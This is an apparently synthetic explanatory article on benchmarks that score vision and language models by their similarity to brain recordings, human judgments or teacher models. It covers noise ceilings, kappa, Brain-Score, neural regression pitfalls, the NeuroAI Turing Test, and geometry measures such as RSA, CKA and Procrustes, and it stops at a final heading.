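# Benchmarks that score AI models by similarity to a reference system

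## What it means to score a model by its similarity to a reference

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. Most benchmarks have an answer key, and a model's score is the share of items it gets right. In a smaller group of benchmarks, the score measures how closely a model's responses match a reference, such as brain recordings, the judgments of a group of people, or another model's outputs.

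Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, label the same 100 photographs. Each mislabels 20, and none of their mistakes are on the same photographs. A person also mislabels 20, sharing 8 of those mistakes with A and 4 with B. A benchmark that scores similarity to the person will rank A above B, even though both classifiers label 80 photographs correctly.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) wanted to rank models by their similarity to a reference because two systems can reach the same accuracy with very different strategies. The problem grows as models approach perfect accuracy, because their scores then barely differ.

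### The four parts of a similarity benchmark

Every such benchmark has a reference system, a probe set, a comparison rule and a ceiling. The reference system is the brain, person, population or model that serves as the standard. The probe set is the inputs, such as photographs or sentences, that both the model and the reference receive. The comparison rule turns the two sets of responses into a single number, the similarity score. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach. It is usually below the top of the scale because people and brains do not respond exactly the same way twice.

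Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, reviewed comparisons of this kind across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They put two further steps between the systems and the final calculation: measuring each system, and inferring its representations from the measurements. The "comparison rule" here includes both steps. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that decisions such as which layer of a network to read and which brain region to record can radically change the result.

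xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on a neuroscience blog, sets out the usual procedure for a brain. The researcher runs every probe through the network and records its activations, which are the numbers that its internal units produce in response. These fill a table with one row per probe and one column per unit. A person in a scanner then sees the same probes, and the recordings fill another table, with the same rows but with one column per recording site. Each row is a representation, the pattern of internal activity that one input produces. Whether the network resembles the brain has now become a question about two tables of different widths.

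Many comparison rules compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Correlation doesn't depend on overall size, so a model whose predictions are all exactly half the recorded values still gets a perfect 1. Often the rule also has adjustable parts, such as a weight for each unit of the network. The researcher then sets the weights using some of the probes and computes the score on the rest, the held-out data. Otherwise, a rule with enough weights could reproduce the recordings it was fitted to, including their noise, and the score would be little evidence about the network.

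The choice of similarity measure can determine which model scores higher. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of how closely vision models match people or primate brains, using 80 models that had a score on every measure. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. A claim that one model is "more human-like" than another therefore means little unless its author names the measure.

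The probe set matters just as much. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture go together, so a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape can give the same answer to every photograph.

### Turing's game and the three kinds of reference

These benchmarks descend from the imitation game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man. The game already has all four parts of a similarity benchmark. The man is the reference, the interrogator's questions are the probes, the interrogator's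 verdict is the comparison rule, and the error rate with two human players serves as a ceiling.

Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. One sample exchange in the paper shows how this kind of test differs from grading against an answer key. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the reply 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The reply would be wrong on an arithmetic exam, but its slowness and small error help in the imitation game because they resemble a person's.

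Turing raised a objection to his own imitation game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. The test is therefore one-sided, since a machine's failure would not show that it cannot think.

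Present-day benchmarks use three kinds of reference, for different reasons. Brain data is usually the reference when researchers want to model the brain itself. A neuroscientist who wants a working model of the visual cortex gains little from a network that classifies images well if its activity doesn't resemble the cortex's. When the reference is human judgments, there is often no other correct answer to compare against. How alike two faces look depends on human perception, so a model of perceived similarity can only be scored against people's judgments. A teacher model is a reference that engineers already trust but find too large or too expensive to run, so they train a smaller student to match it. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the student may have to match the teacher's output probabilities, the geometry of its representations, or the similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs.

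### The noise ceiling

If a person's brain responds a little differently each time the same photograph appears, no model that gives one fixed prediction per photograph can match every recording. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for the limit this sets. Treat each recording as a signal, which the photograph determines, plus random noise. Let S be the variance of the signal across photographs, N the variance of the noise, and n the number of repeated recordings that the researcher averages. For long recordings under constant conditions, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach is

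ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

When each recording contains equal amounts of signal and noise, the ceiling is 0.71 for single recordings and 0.95 for averages of ten. A raw score of 0.60 would be 85% of the ceiling for single recordings and 63% of the ceiling for averages. Researchers therefore commonly divide the raw score by the ceiling before comparing results across datasets.

Nobody can observe the signal without the noise, so the ceiling is always an estimate. A common method is to split the repeats into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. Because each half contains only half the data, the standard Spearman–Brown correction then converts this correlation r into 2r/(1 + r), which is the reliability of the full average. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, because both halves contain noise whereas a perfect model would contain none. *Non-identifiability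 of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the same method to people's ratings of how authentic an image looks.

Maier and colleagues note that researchers often leave out the square root and treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation, which inflates models' scores relative to the ceiling. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a model that scores 0.60 has reached 75% of it. Using 0.64 as the ceiling would raise that figure to 94%. They also find a subtler error in the same direction. When the repeats come from different people, whose brains express a shared signal in different ways, the common estimators tend to underestimate the ceiling. They suggest that this may explain why published scores frequently exceed one type of estimated ceiling. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range.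 For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a ceiling of at least 0.50 would become a normalized score "between 0.40 and 0.80".

For human judgments, the limit on a model's score comes largely from disagreement between people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound for this limit. Each model made one set of predictions for everyone who saw the same faces, but the participants ranked them differently, so no model could match all of them perfectly. The upper bound was calculated by averaging everyone's rankings and scoring that average against each participant in turn. The lower bound was calculated the same way, but with the participant's own rankings left out of the average.

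A model that reaches the ceiling explains as much as the data allow, but it may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that such a model cannot be statistically rejected, and that only more data could reveal its remaining faults. Benchmarks can also use a different bar. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. That bar is typically lower than a ceiling based on repeated recordings of one individual, so a model can nearly meet it while remaining far below the single-individual ceiling.

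### Agreement beyond chance

Correlation suits responses that vary by degree. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the natural measure is the share of items on which two systems agree, and here luck does a good deal of the work. Take classifier A and the person from the opening example. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance alone. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. Its usual form is Cohen's kappa:

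kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Classifier A shares 8 of the person's 20 mistakes, so the two agree on 76 of the 100 photographs, and their kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Classifier B shares 4 of the person's mistakes, the number expected by chance, so its kappa with the person is 0. A and B share no mistakes, so they agree on 60 photographs and their kappa is −0.25.

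Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. For example, we would see a kappa of 0.25 if A copied a quarter of the person's responses.

This reading fails when the classifier and the person differ in accuracy. A classifier that is right on 95% of the photographs makes only 5 mistakes, and even if the person also got all 5 wrong, kappa is only about 0.35. Klein and colleagues point out that a model can therefore look less human merely because it is more accurate. They also found the measure noisy, with a 95% confidence interval that still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials in their simulations.

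Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system. On these images, CORnet-S's errors were much like ResNet-50's and very little like a person's.

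### Three claims that a high score may support

A similarity score compares a model's responses to a probe set with the reference's, and people use it to support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is the prediction claim, which says that the model's activity or output can be used to predict the reference's well on new inputs of the same kind. Researchers can test this directly with held-out data. Prediction is enough for some purposes, such as choosing sentences that will strongly activate a language area of the brain.

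The representation claim is stronger, because it holds that the two systems organise inputs in the same way internally, so that inputs that are similar for one are similar for the other. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as "the same". xcorr distinguishes a match of single units to single neurons, a match of the distances between inputs, and a match that appears only after a linear transformation has stretched or squeezed one set of patterns to fit the other. A network could meet the loosest of these standards but not the strictest.

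The strongest claim, the computation claim, is that the model arrives at its responses by the same process as the reference. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used ranking of vision models, states explicitly that the networks most similar to the brain in function will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

Similar outputs alone don't show that a model and its reference perform the same computation. The sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list for every input but reach it by different steps. Geirhos and colleagues use this example to argue that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. So once noise and unequal accuracy have been ruled out, a clear mismatch in errors is stronger evidence against a shared computation than a match is for one.

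Researchers disagree about whether comparing internal activity is enough to show that two systems use similar algorithms. Feather and colleagues treat similarity of internal activity as a measure of similarity between algorithms. Muttenthaler and colleagues are more cautious, because most comparison rules give more weight to larger differences in activity, while a system may rely just as heavily on a signal that barely changes its activity. Interventions would give more direct evidence. xcorr would like a score for whether damage to part of a network predicts the effect of matching damage to a brain, but knew of none.

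### Representational alignment and AI alignment

Much of this literature calls similarity "alignment". Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree, while AI alignment means that an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend. Representational alignment does not imply AI alignment, though the shared word makes them easy to confuse. Two people can have closely matching visual responses and opposite intentions, and an image classifier whose activity perfectly matched a human visual cortex would still have no intentions to assess.

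Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish similarity to a reference from the goal of giving AI systems human values, which they describe as notoriously hard to define and measure. They conclude that two systems can produce matching outputs without having matching representations, and that matching representations don't guarantee matching outputs. Comparing outputs directly is more common, but they caution that a model that agrees with people throughout a restricted test may stop agreeing with them outside it.

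## Predicting brain recordings from a model's activations

Neural regression, also called forward predictivity, scores a model by how well a linear map from its activations predicts brain recordings. It is the neural part of Brain-Score, the ranking that Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018. A high regression score directly supports the claim that the model's activations can predict the recordings. Whether it supports a stronger claim depends on which features of the input make the predictions succeed.

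### How Brain-Score computes a neural score

Brain-Score's original neural tests use recordings from macaque monkeys. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The monkeys viewed 2,560 images for 100 milliseconds each, and every image showed a single object pasted onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in area V4 and 168 sites in inferotemporal cortex (IT). These are late stages of the ventral stream, the series of brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) that primates use to recognize objects. The researchers averaged each site's activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, which gave one number per site and image.

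The researchers then run the same images through a network and read out the activations of one layer. A layer can have far more units than there are images, so they compress its activations to 1,000 numbers per image, keeping the combinations of units that vary most.

Next comes the linear map. Write z(x) for the activations that image x produces. The predicted responses are

ŷ(x) = W z(x) + b

where W holds one weight for each pairing of an activation with a recording site, and b holds a baseline for each site. To keep so many weights from fitting the noise, a regularized map adds a penalty for large ones. In ridge regression, the most common form, W and b minimize

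Σ ‖y(x) − W z(x) − b‖² + α‖W‖²

Here y(x) is the list of recorded responses, the sum runs over the training images, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For one unit with activation z and one site with response y, both centered on zero, the best weight is Σzy / (Σz² + α). A larger α shrinks the weight toward zero, especially for a unit whose activation hardly varies. Researchers usually try several values of α and keep the one that predicts best on training images left out of the fit.

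*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) uses this formula. It is also the default in a Stanford framework presented in *BBScore* (Kazemian and Al-Karkari, 2026). Brain-Score's original test instead constrains the map with partial least squares regression, which finds 25 combinations of activations that vary most strongly with the recordings and fits weights only for those.

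The researchers fit the map on 90% of the images and predict the responses to the other 10%. They do this ten times with different held-out images. For each site, they correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones, then take the median correlation over all sites so that a few very noisy electrodes don't change the result much.

The last step in scoring a single layer is to correct for the noise ceiling. Brain-Score's code documentation gives a sample result on the IT test with a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives 0.276, and squaring that gives the listed final score of 0.076. Squaring turns a correlation into a share of variance, so a final score of 0.5 on this test means a corrected correlation of about 0.71. Gokce and colleagues report corrected correlations without squaring them, so their numbers are higher than Brain-Score's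 for the same quality of prediction.

These steps produce a score for one layer. The researchers repeat them for the other layers and report the most predictive one for each brain area. Picking the best layer gives a deep network more chances to score well than a shallow one. Gokce and colleagues avoid this bias by using only the training images to choose the layer. CORnet-S needs no search because its designers, Kubilius and colleagues, assigned one block of the network to each of V1, V2, V4 and IT in advance.

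Brain-Score then averages over benchmarks. In 2019 the overall score was the mean of four scores: V4, IT, behavior (how well the model matches people's patterns of success and failure), and how quickly object identity emerges in IT. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) lists separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, along with neural, behavioral and overall averages.

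### The platform and its leaders

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. MIT Quest, a research initiative that develops it with the Swiss university EPFL, describes it as an open platform for vision and language models with dozens of experimental datasets. The *brainscore vision* page in the documentation for BERG, a tool for simulating brain responses, mentions hundreds of vision models. Researchers can run a limited set of public benchmarks on their own computers, but must submit a model to the website to have it scored on all of them. Keeping some data private makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

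The first leaders, in 2018, were the image classifiers DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101, and CORnet-S, which ranked first the following year. By mid-2024, the top two were a Convolutional Vision Transformer and a variant of ResNeXt, according to Ahlert and colleagues. On neural scores alone, those two models ranked only 71st and 75th.

They could lead anyway because the overall score is a plain average of a neural and a behavioral score, and behavioral scores vary more between models. Ahlert and colleagues calculated that behavior explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score and neural prediction only 33.33% (the shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap). Ranking models by their average rank across all metrics, instead of their average raw score, produced an order that correlated only 0.47 with the official one. A high overall rank on Brain-Score is therefore weak evidence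 that a model predicts neurons well, and the scores for separate brain areas are better evidence.

### Recognition accuracy and brain scores

Neuroscientists became interested in these networks because those trained only to label photographs could predict IT responses, and the more accurate ones predicted them better. In one early analysis, the correlation between IT prediction and accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, was 0.92. If the link had held, progress in computer vision would also have produced better models of the brain, and the link would have supported the theory that the demands of object recognition shaped the ventral stream.

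In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues found that the link between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how well it predicts brain responses weakened at about 70% accuracy. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported that newer and more accurate networks predicted IT responses less well on three sets of recordings from the Brain-Score website.

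To find out why, Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Each monkey had viewed only 14 images but looked at many points in each, so the recordings mapped which parts of an image drove the neurons. The trade-off appeared again. The IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues related to faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. Training on more data, using newer architectures or training without labels did not remove the mismatch.

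Training with the "neural harmonizer" did help. It adds a penalty when the pixels that most affect a network's decision differ from the regions that people marked as important for recognizing the object. Six networks trained this way predicted the recordings significantly better than the best of the others. The harmonizer uses human judgments and no neural data, so the improvement did not come from fitting the networks to the monkeys' recordings. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from 28 images and from neurons in areas that the experimenters had selected for their response to faces.

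In a follow-up covering more models, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the best IT scores on Brain-Score rose with accuracy until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet and explained about half of the neural variance, then fell as accuracy increased further. They found the same rise and fall among hundreds of networks from a public library, tested on the mapped recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 model that surpassed human accuracy on a version of ImageNet, matched IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were both associated with better prediction. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design features that Linsley and colleagues examined explained which networks predicted IT better.

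The 2026 scaling study by Gokce and colleagues gives a milder picture. It covers more than 600 vision models and eight datasets, which include electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of human brain measurement: functional MRI (fMRI), EEG and MEG. Gokce and colleagues fitted the scores with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the brain score, X is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, and the other letters are fitted constants. (This α is unrelated to the ridge penalty.) As X grows, the subtracted term shrinks and the score levels off at E. Scores leveled off on every dataset. More training data helped more than more parameters did, and very different architectures ended up with similar scores. CORnet-S did well after little training, but larger amounts of training let vision transformers overtake it.

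Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate models still had higher brain scores on average, though the gains shrank near the top. This seems to conflict with the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Gokce and colleagues averaged over all brain areas and datasets, while Linsley and colleagues looked only at IT and traced the best score at each level of accuracy. A decline confined to IT could disappear in the wider average. Both results count against the early hope, since neither gives a reason to expect that a better image classifier will be a much better model of the brain.

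Gokce and colleagues also found that the largest gains came from improving the map, which is not part of the model. Each time they multiplied the number of recorded responses used to fit it by the same factor, the score rose by a roughly constant amount. For four of the eight datasets, the fitted curve reaches a perfect score when extrapolated well beyond the data. On one large set of monkey recordings, replacing the linear map with a more flexible one raised the average score from 0.801 to 0.846. By comparison, training a vision transformer directly on brain recordings raised its average score across all datasets only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same kind of map and the same amount of fitting data. Gokce and colleagues caution that better prediction does not establish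 that a model shares the brain's mechanism.

### What the map can pick up in images

A flexible map can make good predictions from features that have little to do with what made the model interesting. An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about objects, but its activations still carry information about the image, which the map can use. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared trained and untrained networks with three pathways through the human visual cortex. With a linear map, trained networks reached correlations of 0.180 for the ventral stream, 0.179 for the lateral stream and 0.232 for the dorsal stream, and an untrained network reached about half of each.

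The linear map also gave the dorsal stream the highest score, though neuroscientists associate object recognition mainly with the ventral stream. A stricter measure, based on sparse components of the activity, showed a difference between the streams that the linear map missed. It gave 0.187 for the ventral stream and only 0.058 and 0.047 for the dorsal and lateral streams, close to the untrained baseline.

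Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled test on the monkey recordings behind Brain-Score's classic IT benchmark. Because the experimenters had pasted objects onto random backgrounds, the dataset contained pairs of images showing the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. They fitted the usual map from activations to recordings, then tested it on 168 of these pairs. In the control condition, the network received the image the monkey had seen, and in the swap condition it received the other image in the pair. For all four networks tested, the map explained less than half as much variance in the swap condition as in the control condition.

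Malhotra and Bowers concluded that a large part of the score came from features outside the object, so it could not measure "core object recognition", the ability Brain-Score was meant to model. They added that the predictions left after the swap might not come from recognizing the object either. The two images still share the object's texture, which could produce the predictions by itself.

Feather and colleagues reject this argument, citing evidence that IT encodes properties of a scene that are unrelated to the object's category. If IT neurons respond to the background, even a perfect model of IT would make worse predictions when given the wrong background. This is a good answer to the claim that the networks use backgrounds and IT does not, but it does not make the score a good measure of object recognition, because predicting IT's response to the background still counts toward it. Repeating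 the swap with a second monkey in place of the network would help test their explanation. If predictions of one monkey's IT activity from the other's got worse by the same amount, the drop would be a property of IT and would not count against the networks.

The experiment is part of a wider dispute. Bowers and colleagues had argued that networks which predict brain data well tend to do very poorly on psychological experiments that change one property of an image at a time to test a hypothesis. The Brain-Score team replied that the critics disputed the leading models of human vision without offering alternatives. It also said they avoided public benchmarks in favor of a fragmented approach that models one phenomenon at a time. The team promised to add new comparisons between models and people.

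The lack of a better model is a reason to keep using the networks, but it does not show that a high score reflects a shared mechanism. Adding the critics' experiments to the platform addresses the criticism more directly. The team moved toward this in its 2024 competition, which offered prizes for benchmarks on which the leading models fail (Brain-Score, 2024).

In an August 2026 conference paper, Dujmović and colleagues examined a Brain-Score test of Gestalt processing, the way people group parts of an image into wholes. They concluded that networks that score well on the test do not process Gestalts as people do. MIT Quest includes the paper in its list of research using Brain-Score.

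### Timing and sentence length in language benchmarks

Neural regression works the same way for language. A person reads or hears sentences in a scanner, a language model processes the same text, and the researcher fits a map from the model's activations to the recordings. An influential 2021 study of 43 models found that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest score. On one dataset, it accounted for all of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. The study presented this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimized to predict the next word.

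*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the study's data, focusing mostly on an fMRI dataset known as Pereira. Participants read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan after each sentence. The earlier work had divided the sentences at random into a training set and a test set, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. This matters because fMRI signals change slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

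Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features to exploit only this. They gave each sentence a list of numbers that overlaps with the lists of its neighbors in the same passage but not with lists from other passages. The features contain no information about the words. If sentences 2 and 4 of a passage are in the training set, the map can predict the response to sentence 3 by blending the responses to the other two. With random splits, these features predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did in both of the dataset's experiments. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

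The remedy is to keep whole passages together, so that no passage is used for both training and testing. This contiguous split nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, changing which stage of the model appeared most similar to the brain. The early and late layers scored best with random splits, but the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second.

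Contiguous splits did not remove every shortcut. Several studies had found that untrained language models predict brain activity surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer, the architecture behind these models, is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, predicted the recordings better than any combination that included an untrained GPT2-XL. They also explained how a network with random weights can carry information about sentence length and position. An early step shifts the average activation for each word slightly above zero, and the researchers sum the activations across a sentence, so the total grows with the number of words. The model's position signals are random but the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in a passage receive similar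 activations.

Sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings explained most of the trained GPT2-XL's score. A static word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way in every context. Word meaning in context and sentence structure explained a small additional part. So the trained model captured something about language in the brain, but much simpler descriptions of the text captured most of it.

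The most sweeping negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia's framework, L-PACT, sets four requirements before it counts a model as aligned with a brain:

- The model's activations must predict held-out recordings better than simple features of the text and better than a set of severe controls.
- The model's pattern of scores across recording sites must resemble the pattern that a brain produces.
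- Removing a particular kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, must harm prediction specifically where the brain data suggest it should.
- The model must come close to the agreement between brain recordings.

The severe controls include random features of the same size and the model's own activations shifted in time so that they no longer line up with the words. Jia applied the four requirements to 146 combinations of models and recordings. None met any of the requirements, and in every case the controls explained the apparent match.

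To check that the method could return a positive result, Jia inserted an artificial signal into simulated data, and it passed all four requirements. Jia also tested brain recordings in place of the model on the requirement about patterns across sites. The recordings passed in one dataset but failed in another, so a model's failure on this requirement in the second dataset is only weak evidence against the model.

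The coverage is limited in other ways too. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 come from a single MEG dataset. The six language models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Before any controls, only 35 of the 414 prediction tests produced a correlation above zero. In most cases, then, there was hardly any successful prediction to explain away, so the result is weak evidence about datasets on which models predict well. Jia also acknowledges that severe controls can remove some genuine language-related signal. Like Feghhi and colleagues' analysis, this one supports using strict controls, but it does not show that larger language models would fail them.

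### One brain as the pass mark for another

Rankings by brain score have no natural pass mark. A model may rank first with a score of 0.5, but that doesn't show whether it is a good match to the brain. Feather and colleagues propose a pass mark, which they call the NeuroAI Turing Test, that requires a model to match a brain as well as brains match each other.

The test can use any measure of difference between two sets of responses. The researcher computes this difference for every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each of the same individuals. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two distributions and the model's differences are not systematically larger. A complete model of an organism must pass on both behavior and internal activity, while a model of a single brain area can be tested on that area alone.

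By this standard, some benchmarks are nearly saturated. On the classic IT recordings, models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals, and they do about as well in the visual cortex of mice. But in an area of the monkey's frontal cortex, the best models remain far below that level. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers should replace the nearly saturated benchmarks instead of competing for the last few points.

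The proposal gives scores a meaning that a leaderboard position lacks, but it has two weaknesses. The statistical one is that a test can miss a real difference, especially when there are few animals. Many monkey datasets come from only two animals, so they provide only one pair to compare.

The other weakness is that the result depends heavily on the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard to 47 vision models and fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded brain-to-brain agreement in almost every visual area. With a measure that compares which videos produce similar responses in each system, the models showed no such sign of saturation.

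A model can predict a person's brain recordings better than another person's recordings do, partly because the other person's recordings contain measurement noise and the model's activations don't. Feather and colleagues recommend correcting for this. Höfling and colleagues computed a second reference, in which the average of nine people's recordings predicts the tenth person's. This reference is substantially higher, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

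The models near the top also had little in common. They included V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels; CLIP, which learns to match images with text; and a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. For most brain areas, several such models were statistically tied with the best one. To separate them, Höfling and colleagues used one person's activity in an area such as V1 to predict the activity of every visual area in another person. The resulting scores form a profile of how V1 relates to the rest of the visual cortex, and this profile was highly consistent from person to person. They then computed the same profile for the model layer that best matched V1, and repeated this for the other areas. This analysis relied mainly on the measure of which videos each system treats as alike.

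No model reproduced the profiles as well as another brain did, and V-JEPA 2, which had the best ordinary scores, did poorly for most areas. Under linear regression, its layers predicted V1 and higher visual areas about equally well. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1 should predict the higher areas less well, because those areas respond to more complex features that a linear map should not be able to recover from V1 activity. They think such a model can be useful for predicting brain responses, but that the claim that it computes as the brain does needs stronger evidence.

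## Comparing the geometry of two representations

A neural regression score depends partly on the fitted map, which can amplify a faint signal in the model until it matches a strong one in the brain. Another family of scores fits no predictive map and compares the geometry of the two representations, meaning which inputs produce similar or different activity within each system. Researchers can't say which of a network's 1,000 units corresponds to which of 168 electrodes, but they can measure the distance between the responses to two photographs in each system.

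### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. The researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs within each system, commonly one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation patterns. A set of 100 photographs has 4,950 pairs, so each system yields a table of 4,950 dissimilarities. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

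Suppose a network's dissimilarities are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.7 for cat and truck, and 0.8 for dog and truck, while a brain area's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The three pairs are in the same order in both systems, so Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 1. Pearson's correlation is 0.89. Two RSA scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same dissimilarity measure and the same kind of correlation.

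### CKA and Procrustes similarity

For the other two scores, put the reference's activations in a table X and the model's in a table Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. The product XᵀY then shows how strongly each unit of the reference varies together with each unit of the model. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from treating XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of similarities between inputs, as two long lists and taking the cosine of the angle between them. CKA is thus a close relative of RSA.

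Procrustes similarity treats each representation as a cloud of points, one per input, and rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as well as possible. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use the angle that remains after the best rotation Q:

θ = min over Q of arccos( ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

score = 1 − 2θ/π

⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The second line rescales the angle so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The rotation is a kind of fitted map, but it cannot stretch or shrink anything.

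Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, changes none of these scores. This makes sense if only the relations between inputs matter, but it means the scores ignore what each unit responds to. For example, suppose one neuron in a brain area responds to faces and another to houses, while one unit in a network responds to the sum of those two signals and another to their difference, both scaled to keep the distances between inputs the same. The network gets a perfect score even though neither of its units behaves like either neuron. RSA with rank correlation also misses any distortion that changes the dissimilarities but keeps their order, while CKA and Procrustes similarity detect it.

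### A missing component

Suppose the reference has two uncorrelated components, with variances 10 and 1, and a model reproduces only the first. CKA is then 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10), or about 0.995. A regression from the model to the reference explains 10 of the 11 units of variance, a proportion of about 0.91. For Procrustes similarity, the cosine of the angle is 10 / √(11 × 10), or about 0.953, which gives a rescaled score of 0.805.

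If the large component of the reference system's activity tracks how bright the scene is and the small one tracks whether the animal should turn left or right, a model that reproduces only the large component will have a nearly perfect CKA even though it has no information about which way to turn.

A second model contains both components but gives each a variance of 10. The correct turn is easy to read from its activity, and regression predicts the reference perfectly. CKA and Procrustes similarity still rank this model below the one that lacks a component, because its components' relative variances differ from the reference's.

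| Score | Model with the first component only | Model with both components at equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.774 |
| Procrustes similarity, rescaled | 0.805 | 0.695 |
| Variance explained by regression | 0.909 | 1.000 |

The better model therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Regression is better for finding out whether the information is present, and the other two for whether it is equally prominent in both systems.

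CKA falls so little when the component is missing because it depends on squared variances. Cloos and colleagues showed that when noise of equal variance replaces one component of a representation, CKA falls by that component's share of the summed squared variances, while the cosine in Procrustes similarity falls by its share of the summed variances. In the example, those shares are 1/101 for CKA and 1/11 for Procrustes. Results from recordings in five monkey experiments followed the predicted curves. Cloos and colleagues also optimized artificial data for a high CKA and found that the data could still lack a variable the monkeys needed for their task.

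### How far the measures agree

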